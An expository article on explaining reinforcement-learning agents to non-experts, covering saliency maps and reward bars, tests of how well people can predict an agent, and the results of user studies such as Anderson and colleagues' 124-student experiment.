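# Explaining an AI agent's behaviour to non-experts: presentation formats and how studies test understanding

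## Agents, policies and the people who need them explained

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule behind those choices. Explaining a policy means describing that rule, or what follows from it, in a way that helps a person predict the agent, correct it or decide whether to rely on it. Research on this is called explainable reinforcement learning, after the method used to train most of the agents it studies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. Many of the founding experiments with human participants date from 2018 to 2023 and used small agents that played games or drove simulated cars.

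### A car on a three-lane highway

HighwayEnv is a driving simulator popular with researchers. In its standard task, as described on the Farama Foundation's documentation page *Highway*, an agent controls one car among fifty other vehicles and makes one decision a second for forty seconds. The road has four lanes by default, but the number can be changed, and three are enough here.

The **state** is the situation at one moment, as the agent receives it. In the version of the simulator that Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, built, the agent receives 25 numbers: for its own car and the four nearest vehicles ahead, whether the vehicle is there, its position along and across the road, and its speed in each direction. The **actions** are five: move left, move right, speed up, slow down, carry on. The policy maps each state to one of these, or to a probability for each. After every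 action the agent receives a **reward**, which is a single number:

reward = −1 (if the car crashes) + 0.4 × speed + 0.1 × lane

Speed runs from 0 (at 20 metres per second or less) to 1 (at 30 or more), and lane runs from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, with the middle lane at 0.5. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error to collect as much of this reward as it can over time.

The **Q-value** of an action is the agent's estimate of the total future reward it will get if it takes that action in the present state and follows its policy afterwards:

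Q(s, a) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The average covers the ways the traffic might develop. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the car is in the right lane at 22 metres per second, stuck behind a truck, and earns a reward of 0.18 a second. Changing to the middle lane takes 0.05 off its reward in the first second, leaving 0.13. The car then accelerates to 26 metres per second, earning 0.29 in the next second, and travels at 30 from the third second on, earning 0.45 a second. Over ten seconds, with γ at 0.9 and no crash, staying behind the truck gives a total discounted reward of about 1.17, and changing lanes gives about 2.47. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value therefore changes lanes.

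A person can read the policy for a tiny game directly, because a table can list every state with its action. No table could list every combination of twenty-five continuously varying numbers, so researchers use a neural network instead, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose constants (the weights) are adjusted during training. Even a modest network for this car, with two hidden layers of 256 units each, has about 74,000 weights. No single weight stands for "truck" or "overtake", and someone who read all of them still might not know whether the car will brake for a merging van.

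### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classification

A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs gives one answer per photograph, and a mistake on one doesn't affect which photograph comes next. An explanation of its answer can therefore mark just the ears and whiskers. Researchers have applied the same methods to agents, but Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) object in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* that these methods neglect the sequence. The objection seems right. Overtaking, for example, takes at least three actions (left, faster, right again), and each changes the state in which the agent chooses the next. A heat map over the 25 numbers at the moment of the first action may correctly mark the truck, but it omits the agent's reason for overtaking, which is the higher speed it expects several seconds later.

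Rewards also come late, and the Q-value doesn't show how late. The figure 2.47 doesn't show that the car earns less reward in the first second after the lane change than it would by staying put. A passenger who judges the car on that second alone sees it leave the lane with the higher reward for no gain, and may well conclude that it has made a mistake. Ruggeri and colleagues propose splitting the Q-value into the reward the agent can expect at each future step, which here would give 0.13, 0.29, 0.45 and so on. Their method also gives the chance of an event, such as a collision, at each step.

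Some faults are visible only across many actions. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that answers 10% of all requests with *The Final Countdown*. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so only its frequency needs explaining. Their highway agent learned early in training to survive by driving slowly and keeping right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85 over the first four million steps. It then learned to speed up. It crashed more often, but the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties, so the change was an improvement as measured by its reward. Even an accurate explanation of one lane change would probably not reveal this trade-off, which is surely the first thing a passenger would want to know.

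### Content and format

An explanation's content is the information it conveys, and its format is how that information is presented. Rachum and colleagues deliberately separate the two by specifying what an explanation is about but leaving its format open, so it could be a saliency map (a heat map over the agent's input), a table, a plot or text. The same content can be presented in several formats, as the lane change illustrates.

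| Content | For the lane change | Formats that could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The truck's distance and speed had the most influence on the choice | Heat map, bar chart, sentence |
| Goals | Drive fast, avoid crashes, keep right where possible | Text, chart of reward terms |
| Causes | The truck is slow, so staying behind it keeps the car slow | Text, diagram, dialogue |
| Expected outcomes | Less reward for one second, more afterwards | Chart over time, sentence |
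| Examples | Earlier occasions on which the car met a slow truck | Video clips, still images |

The distinction matters most when an experiment compares two explanations. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) compared saliency maps, which show what goes into an agent's decision, with bars showing the types of reward the agent expected to result from it. If one group of participants does better in such a comparison, the reason may be the format, heat map or bar chart, or the information it presents. To test format alone, a researcher has to keep the content the same.

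### One decision or the whole policy

A local explanation accounts for one decision in one state, such as why a car moved left just now. A global explanation describes how the agent behaves in general, such as how the car responds to slow traffic. Some explanations fall between the two and cover a particular run, for instance by identifying which moments led to a crash. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys and counted 105 papers on single actions, 192 on whole policies and only 11 on particular runs.

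Anderson and colleagues designed their experiment on the assumption that people can work out how an agent behaves overall from explanations of single decisions. They explained the agent's decisions one at a time and then asked participants to describe how it worked overall. Their game had 14 decisions in all. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, which would mean hundreds of explanations to review. At that scale, a person or an algorithm has to choose which decisions people see, and that choice shapes their impression of the agent.

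Explanations also differ in where they come from. An intrinsic explanation is built into the agent, whose policy has a form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a decision tree. A post-hoc explanation comes from a method applied to an opaque policy after training. One common method trains a small decision tree to imitate the policy network and then displays the tree. Intrinsic explanations have the advantage of always matching the policy, while an imitation tree is wrong wherever it disagrees with the network. But this literature calls a policy "interpretable" because of its form, whether or not a particular reader can understand it. The category in Saulières includes policies written as equations and computer programs, which few non-experts could follow.

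### Who the non-experts are

A non-expert here is someone without training in AI, who may still be highly skilled at something else, such as nursing or operating a crane. Studies use different criteria. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) recruited people with no background in computer science, which is a stricter criterion than having no training in AI.

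Gyevnar and Towers argue that an explanation has to suit its audience. One that helps a researcher debug a fault may not help an end user decide how far to trust the agent. They also distinguish between people who oversee an agent, people it assists, and people who act alongside it in the same space. It is also reasonable to ask what the people in each group can do about the agent.

A passenger deciding whether to take over from an automated car needs to know within a second or two whether a surprising manoeuvre is deliberate. A passenger deciding whether to ride again needs to know how the car trades speed against the risk of a crash. A patient whose doctor consults a policy for drug doses has more time to decide whether to accept the recommendation, and needs to know what the policy aims to achieve, what the alternatives were, and what doctor and patient should expect over the coming days.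 Someone who works beside a robot arm needs to know where the arm will go next and what makes it stop, but usually doesn't need to know why it moves as it does. Someone who gives a software agent a job, such as booking travel or sorting mail, is often absent while it works, and so needs to know beforehand what the agent will do without asking, and afterwards what it did.

A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. The person next to the robot arm needs an immediate, local explanation of what the arm is doing, while the passenger deciding whether to ride again needs a global explanation of how the vehicle generally behaves.

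### Mental models and four principles

If the explanation works, it gives all these people a mental model, an internal picture of how the agent works that they use to predict its behaviour. Anderson and colleagues offer a rough scale, on which a good mental model lets a person understand what the system does and a very good one lets the person predict what it will do next. Simulatability, the ability to make that prediction with an explanation's help, is one of several things that researchers test. Kulesza and colleagues separate functional models, which are enough to use a thing, from structural ones, which include how and why it works. A functional model of a car might be "It overtakes slow trucks", while a structural one might be "It overtakes when the speed it expects to gain is worth more than the lane it gives up". Only the structural model would lead someone to suspect that the car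 also accepts some crashes.

People form mental models of a system even when no one explains it, and poor models are hard to correct, which is a reason to get the first explanation right. Kulesza and colleagues describe an earlier study of office software in which users who met evidence that contradicted their model often tried to fit it into that model.

Kulesza and co-workers proposed four principles for explaining AI systems to non-experts, which Anderson and colleagues later applied to reinforcement learning agents: be iterative, be sound, be complete, and do not overwhelm. An iterative explanation lets understanding build up over many encounters instead of delivering it in one lecture. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system, and completeness ("the whole truth") is the extent to which the explanation covers all of the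 system. If the car's explanation mentions only the truck when the agent also took account of a van in the next lane, it is sound but incomplete. If it presents the policy as one simple rule about distance, it is unsound.

The evidence behind soundness and completeness comes largely from the 2013 study. Seventeen people listened to songs from a music recommender, read printed explanations of why it had picked each one, and told a researcher what they thought the reason was. The explanations came in four versions. The soundest described the real procedure, in which a hundred decision trees vote on each song, and the least sound replaced it with a tree containing a single question. The less complete versions left out details such as how the system worked overall or its degree of certainty. Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's mental model by subtracting wrong statements from right ones,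 on a scale from 0 to 10.

The researchers expected the medium version to work best, but most of its readers scored near the bottom. The fullest and most accurate version produced three of the four best scores, while equally accurate explanations with large gaps produced some of the worst. Readers of the complete but oversimplified version did fairly well on average but gave the three lowest trust ratings. One of them could not understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness. With four or five people per version, these results are only suggestive, and because the study used a song recommender, they may not apply to agents that have to plan actions such as overtaking a car. Still, they are evidence against assuming that the simplest explanation is best for non-experts.

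A complete explanation can overwhelm people, but simplifying it loses information or accuracy. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) note in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* that explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree sacrifices soundness, while explaining a model with 10,000 features by its ten most important ones sacrifices completeness. The problem is worse for policies because they unfold over time. A complete account of the highway car's forty seconds would include 200 Q-values, in addition to any reasons for its actions.

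Leaving information out of an explanation also causes problems, because people fill the gaps themselves. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, note that users infer incorrect information that an explanation never conveyed, and propose pairing explanations so that one supplies what the other lacks. Giving people complete information doesn't always prevent this. All seventeen participants in the 2013 study assumed at some point that the recommender used data it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although every version came with a full list of its inputs.

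The most promising solution is probably the principle of being iterative. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) compared summaries with detailed explanations, which people either received all at once or opened step by step. Those who opened the detail step by step took in significantly more and reported about the same mental load as those who read summaries. Detail delivered all at once overloaded people and did not consistently beat the summaries. The study was about the data behind a model, not an agent's actions, and its participants could go at their own pace. A patient considering a dose can do that too, but a passenger whose car has just swung left cannot, so most of the explaining has to happen before the journey.

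## Tests of whether a person has understood an agent

Performance measures score people on questions about an agent that have right and wrong answers. Someone with a good mental model of the agent can answer them correctly. Most of these measures test simulatability, which is how well a person can predict what the agent will do. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites a definition of explainability itself as the degree to which people can consistently predict a model's result.

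*CausalXRL* (2026) asked participants to rate how strongly they agreed that they could anticipate the agents' next moves. These ratings measure confidence rather than the ability to predict an agent, since a confident person can still get every prediction wrong.

Gyevnar and Towers published a catalogue of performance measures for explained agents in January 2025, and illustrated it with a small grid world. Trees, rocks and water block some of the tiles. Villagers farm, skeletons try to kill everyone else, and soldiers try to protect the villagers. The agent controls one soldier, which can attack or move north, south, east or west. In their example, a skeleton is approaching a lone villager in the north-east. A second skeleton is nearer the soldier, but the soldier moves north to protect the villager.

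### Predicting the next action

The participant sees a state *s* and an explanation *E*, and names the action that the agent will take. The answer is right if it equals π(*s*), the action that the policy π gives for that state. Over a set of test states,

score = (number of states in which the answer equals π(*s*)) ÷ (number of test states)

For the soldier, there are five options and the right answer is "north". The test is popular because it is easy to set up and mark. The researcher only has to run the policy on each state and record what it does. The test is awkward to use when an agent has too many actions to list, as with the angle of a steering wheel. The researcher then has to offer a few of them, and the difficulty depends on which ones are offered. Telling a left turn from a right turn is much easier than telling a 10-degree turn from a 12-degree one.

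Some policies give each action a probability, which limits the score anyone can reach on a prediction test. If an agent moves north 70% of the time in a given state and attacks 30% of the time, a participant who knows this and always predicts north will still be wrong 30% of the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting the most likely action as the right answer.

The test doesn't measure whether participants understand the agent's reasons, so one who thinks the soldier is going north to chase skeletons for sport gets the same mark as one who knows it is guarding the villager. Gyevnar and Towers suggest extending the test to the next several actions, or to the action the agent rates worst. A longer sequence is harder to guess, since three moves with five options each leave a 1 in 125 chance of guessing correctly. But the participant also has to predict what the skeletons will do,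 so a wrong answer may come from misjudging them rather than the soldier.

*ReShap* (2026) used a version of this test with agents that play Atari video games. Participants received selected game states and a readable form of the agent's policy, and worked out by hand which action the agent would take. This is a fair test of whether people can read the policy, but someone could apply every rule correctly and still be unable to describe how the agent plays.

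### Predicting goals and sub-goals

For goal prediction, the researcher trains several agents in the same world, each with its own reward function, and describes each goal in ordinary words. The participant sees a state and an explanation of one agent's decision, and picks that agent's goal from the list. The goals listed for the soldier might be to protect the villager, to kill only skeletons, or to die as soon as possible. The right answer is the goal encoded in the agent's reward function.

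The choice of goals on the list affects the score. Most people would rule out the third goal as absurd, which leaves them a one-in-two guess between the other two. There is still a good reason to include it, because a person checking an agent for faults needs to be able to recognise an absurd goal. An explanation can also reveal a goal through an incidental detail. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran this test on agents playing Ms. Pacman. Only one of the four goals involved negative rewards, so people who saw the expected rewards could identify it by the minus sign.

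The best test states are probably those in which two goals lead to the same move. For example, a soldier that protects villagers and one that only hunts skeletons might both walk north, so a participant who knows the move still needs the explanation to tell which goal the soldier has.

A harder problem is that an agent may not have learned to pursue its goal well. At one stage, the highway car described earlier drove slowly in the right-hand lane, although its reward function also rewarded speed. Someone who watched it then and chose "avoid crashes at any cost" would have got the question wrong, even though that answer accurately described the car's behaviour.

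Sub-goal prediction tests whether a person can tell what the agent is working towards over its next few actions. The soldier might be heading for the nearest bridge, attacking the skeleton in front of it or making for the skeletons' cave. The test is useful for long tasks, where one action reveals little and the final goal is too distant to explain what the agent is doing now. However, Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective method for establishing an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label the states by hand. The score then measures agreement with the researchers' interpretation of the agent. Researchers could drop any state on which two labellers disagree, but that would remove the ambiguous moments when people most need an explanation.

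### Predicting what would change the action

In a counterfactual test, the participant has to know how the agent's choice depends on the situation. Gyevnar and Towers describe two versions, in which the participant finds a changed state *s′* where the agent would either choose a different action, π(*s′*) ≠ π(*s*), or choose a particular action *A*, π(*s′*) = *A*. They might pick from a list of changes (remove the nearest skeleton, remove the farther bridge, move the villager) or edit the map themselves. Moving the villager three tiles closer to the soldier is a correct answer, because the skeleton that threatens the villager then turns north-west and the soldier has time to attack the nearer skeleton.

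The researcher marks the answer by running the policy on the edited map. Marking is much harder if the question asks for the *smallest* change that works, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller one. If the map has ten objects and each could move to any of fifty tiles, there are 500 ways to move one object and 112,500 ways to move two.

The term "counterfactual" is used for two different tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguished forward simulation, where people predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, from counterfactual simulation, where they work out how to change the input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, because that is easier to run at scale. In the soldier example,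 they would ask, "The villager is now three tiles closer. What does the soldier do?" This is next-action prediction in a neighbouring state. It demands less of the participant than finding the change, and scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

Researchers also have to decide whether to accept "I can't tell" as an answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which studied language models, allows it because an explanation may not settle what the model will output on some inputs. Hase and Bansal required an answer every time, to avoid favouring explanations that apply to very few cases. The choice can change a result substantially. For example, an explanation might cover only 10 of 100 states and let people predict 9 of those correctly. It scores 90% on the states where people felt able to answer. If they also have to guess among five options in the other 90 states, they'll get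 about 18 more right, and the score falls to 27%. Reporting coverage alongside accuracy would show both how often the explanation applies and how well people predict when it does.

### Describing an agent, choosing between agents, and time

In a free description, participants write in their own words how they think the agent works, and researchers mark the text against a rubric, as Anderson and colleagues did. This can reveal beliefs that nobody would have thought to list as options, such as the one about the singer's tone of voice in the 2013 recommender study. But marking takes time and judgement, and some people can predict an agent better than they can describe it. Also, if researchers subtract the number of wrong statements from the number of right ones, a participant who writes one of each gets the same score as one who writes nothing.

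Another test has people choose the better of two agents. Towers and colleagues describe a version by Septon and co-workers, who ranked a series of reward functions from the best human play down to irrational play and trained an agent on each. Participants compared two randomly chosen agents, and the right answer was the one with the higher-ranked reward function. Many real decisions have this form, such as which of two robots to buy. However, guessing gets about half the answers right, and people can choose correctly for a bad reason, perhaps because one agent looks busier. Which agent is better also depends on who ranks them. Someone who cares more about killing skeletons than saving villagers in the game might understand both agents perfectly and still choose the lower-ranked one.

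Researchers can also record how long participants take on any of these tests. Gyevnar and Towers treat time as a rough measure of mental effort and warn that it is very noisy. A quick answer may mean that the explanation was clear or that the participant gave up. In the Ms. Pacman experiment, right and wrong answers took about equally long for three of the four explanation types. Time is easiest to interpret when speed and accuracy rise or fall together, as in a study cited in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018), where people understood sets of independent if-then rules faster and more accurately than a competing kind of rule list. Whether faster but less accurate answers are an improvement depends on the use. A passenger with two seconds to react might accept the lower accuracy, but a patient considering a drug dose should not.

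### Explanations that give away the answer

A next-action test can't measure understanding if the explanation states the agent's next action. For example, participants told that "The soldier will move north to protect the villager" can get full marks by copying the word "north", although this may be the most useful explanation for the person playing the villager. Each test excludes some explanations in this way.

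| Test | Example of an explanation it can't score | Example of one it can |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | "The soldier will move north" | "The soldier protects villagers" |
| Goal | "The soldier protects villagers" | "The soldier will move north" |
| Sub-goal | "The soldier is heading for the nearest bridge" | "The soldier will move north" |
| Counterfactual | "If the villager were three tiles closer, the soldier would attack" | A heat map over the grid |

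Like a written explanation, a chart can give away the agent's next action. If the soldier always picks the action with the highest Q-value, its next action is the tallest bar in a chart of Q-values for its present state. A study that relies on a single test may therefore leave out the explanations that would help people most, for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Hase and Bansal found the same fault in earlier experiments on classifiers, three of which tested people on the same items they had explained. One method they studied, LIME, lists the features that led a classifier to its answer and shows the predicted probability of that answer. Hase and Bansal instead explained one set of examples and tested people on another. Gyevnar and Towers similarly imagine participants learning from Q-value charts in various scenarios before predicting the soldier's move in a new one.

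Testing participants on cases that were not explained to them makes the test harder, because they have to generalise from the explained cases. That seems right for a global explanation, but it is less fair to a local one, which may fully explain one decision without applying to the next.

### What a score has to beat

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without something to compare it to. Suppose the soldier can only move in four directions and moves north in 55 of 100 test states, so someone who always guessed north would get 55% right. Suppose also that people who see an explanation get 60% right, and people who don't get 45% right.

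Guessing at random would score 25%. The groups with and without the explanation both clearly did better than that. People can use what they already know, for instance that soldiers fight skeletons, so scoring above chance is no evidence that the explanation worked.

The 15-point gap between the groups is better evidence. If the researcher assigned people to the groups at random, gave both groups the same states and tested enough people to rule out luck, the explanation caused the improvement. For this reason, Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a no-explanation group in every study. They add that in some studies this group could receive a plain description of the agent's next action. Any advantage over that group would then have to come from information beyond the action itself.

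Even so, the gap doesn't reveal *what* people learned. Answering "north" every time would score 55%, which beats the group without the explanation and falls only 5 points short of the group with it. The explanation may have taught people little more than that the soldier usually goes north, and the total can't settle the matter. Here are two participants who both score 60%:

| | Right when the soldier moves north (55 states) | Right when it moves elsewhere (45 states) | Total |
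|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "north" | 55 | 0 | 55% |
| Participant A | 55 | 5 | 60% |
| Participant B | 33 | 27 | 60% |

Participant A answers "north" almost every time, while participant B can tell the situations apart. If the researcher chose the test states so that each direction was right equally often, always answering "north" would score 25%, participant A would drop to about 33% and participant B would stay at 60%. However, the balanced score would not measure how often a person would be right in ordinary play, where north is the most common move. Reporting accuracy separately for each action would let readers work out both the balanced score and the accuracy in ordinary play.

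People can also score well without understanding the agent by answering with whatever a sensible player would do, which works whenever the agent plays sensibly. Hase and Bansal guarded against a similar shortcut in tests about classifiers by balancing cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so that knowing the true answer didn't help. For an agent, that would mean including plenty of states in which the soldier blunders.

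Few explanations show a clear benefit when a study also measures how well people predict without them. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 trained undergraduates, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The study used two kinds of data, film reviews and tables of personal details. Before seeing any explanations, participants correctly predicted the classifier's output 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for tables, where guessing would score 50%. Without this first measurement, almost any of the methods would have seemed to help. Of the ten combinations of method and data, only LIME with tables clearly improved predictions, by about 11 points. The study tested classifiers, not agents, and the uncertainty on each figure was around 10 points either way, so it could have missed smaller benefits.

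### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by how close they come to an explanation's intended use. At the top level, application-grounded evaluation, the people who would use the explanation do the real task or part of it. For example, a hospital might give doctors a dosing policy with explanations and count how many bad recommendations they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding baseline for comparison, which is how much an explanation written by another person would help with the same task.

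Human-grounded evaluation, one step down, has lay people do a simplified task, as in the soldier tests. These tests are cheaper and can include far more people, and the researcher can hold everything constant except the factor being studied, such as a severe time limit. But simplification removes the stakes, the expertise and usually the decision itself. A participant who correctly predicts the next dose hasn't had to decide whether to give it. Participants are also usually paid to read the explanation, whereas a doctor might be too busy to read it or might spot a strange dose without it.

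Nobody has established which simplified tasks preserve what matters about the real ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed building a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and the measured benefit in each cell, then looking for factors that similar tasks share. They acknowledged that this would take substantial resources, because every cell needs a trial in a real application. They recommended that, in the meantime, researchers claim no more than their level of evaluation supports.

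The third level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. The researcher calculates a score from the explanation itself, such as the number of branches in a decision tree, so the result is not evidence that a person can use the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of explanation, when a method is still immature, or when a human experiment would be unethical. Plausible scores can mislead. For example, a score that rewarded brevity would have ranked last the explanations that produced most of the best mental models in the 2013 recommender study. Still, of the 238 papers that Saulières counted squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, with a cut-off of 2024, only 55 had tested their method in a user study.

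Some researchers now use AI models as substitute participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another with the help of explanations, and compares it with a model trained without them. Using substitutes makes simulatability tests cheap to run, but a substitute may succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had got half the test items wrong, so always giving the true answer would have scored 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored over 70% when given a description of the task but no explanations or examples, which means they matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

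Hiding the category names, so that the language models couldn't do the task themselves, created a different problem. The highest-scoring "explanation" revealed the hidden names and contained no information about the classifier. Prior knowledge and explanations that give away the answer also affect tests with people. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors in the test, and adding a deliberately uninformative explanation of this kind as a baseline that any real explanation should beat.

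## Saliency maps and reward bars

The brightest colours in a saliency map mark the parts of the input that the agent's output is most sensitive to. Reward bars show what the agent expects to gain and lose from each action. The main experiments on whether these two formats help non-experts are from 2018 to 2020.

### How to make a saliency map

Perturbation is a common method. A program changes one part of the input, runs the agent again and measures how much the output changes. After doing this for every part, it colours each one by the size of its effect. If the output is a Q-value and *s′* is the altered state,

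saliency = |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The highway car shows how easily a saliency map can be misread. The car's input includes a number for whether the truck ahead is present, and setting it to zero removes the truck. The Q-value for carrying on then rises from 1.17 to about 2.79, because the car can speed up in its own lane, so the truck is bright on a map of that Q-value. The Q-value for moving left, the chosen action, hardly changes, because the car would have left the truck behind anyway. A map of that Q-value would therefore leave the truck dark, even though the truck is the reason for changing lanes. Perturbation can also miss the importance of empty space. The lane change depends on the middle lane being empty, but a program that only removes vehicles can't test how much that matters.

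Methods differ in what they change and which output they measure. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of the screen at a time. Covering the patch with a grey square would have been simpler, but the square's edges are new information that the agent might react to. Their measure was

S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π(I) is the list of scores that the agent gives its possible actions on the original screen and π(I′) is the same list for the blurred one. Because this covers every action, it would mark the truck.

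In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) painted over one whole object at a time with the background colour and kept the sign of the resulting change in an action's Q-value. In Ms. Pacman, a pellet counts in favour of an action if removing the pellet lowers that action's Q-value, while a ghost counts against the action if removing the ghost raises it.

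### How to split a Q-value into bars

In reward decomposition, the designer names several types of reward, and after every action the agent receives a separate number for each type instead of a single total. It learns a Q-value for each type *c* and chooses the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Each term becomes one bar. Ruggeri and colleagues' method, described earlier, splits the same total by time step instead of by type. The bars' advantage over a heat map is that they show exactly the numbers the agent adds up to make its choice, so they are sound in Kulesza's sense. But the designer has to pick the types before training the agent.

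The highway car's reward already has three types: speed, lane and crashes. Suppose there is now a van in the middle lane, and moving left carries a 20% chance of hitting it immediately. If the car gets through, it speeds up as before. Over ten seconds, with γ at 0.9, accurate estimates would be:

| | Speed | Lane | Crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Move left | 1.73 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 1.80 |

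The bars show that by moving left, the car accepts a one-in-five chance of a crash in return for speed. The totals alone make this look like an easy choice. The bars don't show when the crash might happen. Because later penalties count for less, a bar of −0.20 could also mean a 30% chance of a crash four seconds from now.

### An experiment with 124 students

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested both formats in one experiment, which they reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) and analysed at greater length in a 2020 article. They recruited 124 students at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. About half were studying engineering, and 78% had spent at least ten hours playing real-time strategy games, the kind of game used in the experiment.

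The agent controlled a tank. Each of the four quadrants around the tank held an object, and at each decision the agent had to attack one of the four. The objects were friendly or enemy forts, towns, cities and tanks. The agent earned points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends were damaged. The researchers built the game partly because a commercial game such as StarCraft II offers around 10²⁶ possible actions, and viewers can easily miss the ones that matter. They trained the agent for 30,000 games with six types of reward, such as one for destroying an enemy fort.

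All participants saw the same 14 decisions. For each one, they looked at the game map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. They then saw what the agent did. One group also saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and one got no explanation. Because the explanations came after the prediction, they could only help with later decisions.

The program made the saliency maps by changing objects in ways that matter in the game. It removed a tank, for example, or turned a friend into an enemy, a city into a fort or a large object into a small one. It also raised and lowered each object's health by 30%. Each kind of change had its own map, so explaining one number took five maps.

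After the last decision, participants described in their own words how the agent worked. Two researchers marked a fifth of the descriptions separately, and once they had reached about 90% agreement, one of them marked the rest. The main items in the rubric, which Anderson and colleagues published in full in 2020, were these:

| The description says that the agent | Points |
|---|---|
| Follows a consistent rule | 25 |
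| Tries to maximise its score | 25 |
| Attacks enemies rather than friends | 25 |
| Prefers large targets | 12.5 |
| Prefers healthy targets | 12.5 |
| Expects penalties that it has no reason to expect | 10 extra |
| Looks ahead to future decisions | 5 extra |
| Behaves differently when it is about to die | 5 extra |
| Tries to protect its friends (it doesn't) | −5 |
| Tries to preserve itself (it doesn't) | −15 |
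| Has some goal other than its score | −15 |

### What people learned about the agent

People who saw both formats described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = .005). The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points. Neither format alone significantly improved people's descriptions compared with no explanation.

Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups to isolate the effect of each format. The 62 people who saw bars, with or without maps, scored higher than the 62 who didn't (p = .012). People who saw maps also scored higher than those who didn't, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .086).

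Some of the benefit of the bars may come from the rubric. A description earned 25 points for saying that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the tutorial nearly gave this away by introducing the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future". Of the 46 people who said the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen bars. This item alone would put the people with bars about 10 points ahead on average. The statement is true, but they could have learned it from one sentence in the tutorial rather than from watching the bars.

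Only eight people pointed out a fault in the agent that Anderson and colleagues call its "paranoia", and all eight had seen the bars. The tutorial can't explain this result. The fault arose during training, when the agent sometimes chose actions at random to explore, and some of those actions hit its own side. Its Q-values came to include the penalties for such accidents in future. The random actions stopped once training ended, but the Q-values stayed the same. As a result, the bars for damage to friends were often strongly negative even for attacks on enemies.

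That is unlikely to be a coincidence, and finding faults is one of the best reasons to explain an agent. But the other 54 people who saw the bars didn't mention it. The case also illustrates the limits of a sound explanation, since the bars accurately showed the agent's expectations but those expectations were wrong.

The evidence that saliency maps have a special strength is weaker. Of the fifteen people who noticed that the agent became reckless when it was about to die, ten had seen maps. Half of all participants saw maps, so a split of ten to five could easily be due to chance.

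The bars may have helped people with less gaming experience catch up. In the groups without bars, people with more gaming experience tended to write better descriptions, with correlations of 0.44 for those who saw no explanation and 0.31 for those who saw only maps. In the groups with bars, the correlations were slightly negative. Each group had only about 30 people, so this result needs another study before anyone relies on it.

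### Predicting the agent's next attack

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. No group was consistently best at predicting the agent, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people who saw no explanation got the answer right, which left little room for an explanation to improve accuracy.

Other decisions were hard for almost everyone to predict. In one, an enemy tank was threatening a friendly city, and many people expected the agent to attack the tank. It attacked an enemy fort instead, and 77% of participants predicted wrongly. The agent generally ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. At all three decisions with enemy tanks, the two groups that saw reward bars made the best predictions. Some people in those groups had worked out that forts were worth more points.

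At another decision, the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of three similar enemies, and every participant who had seen only the reward bars predicted wrongly. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants needed the saliency maps, which showed how sensitive the agent was to its own health. But even the group that saw both formats did no better than chance.

A single average would have hidden these differences, as the total score hid the difference between the two participants in the soldier example. But Anderson and colleagues grouped the decisions only after seeing the results, so their claims about where each format helps are hypotheses.

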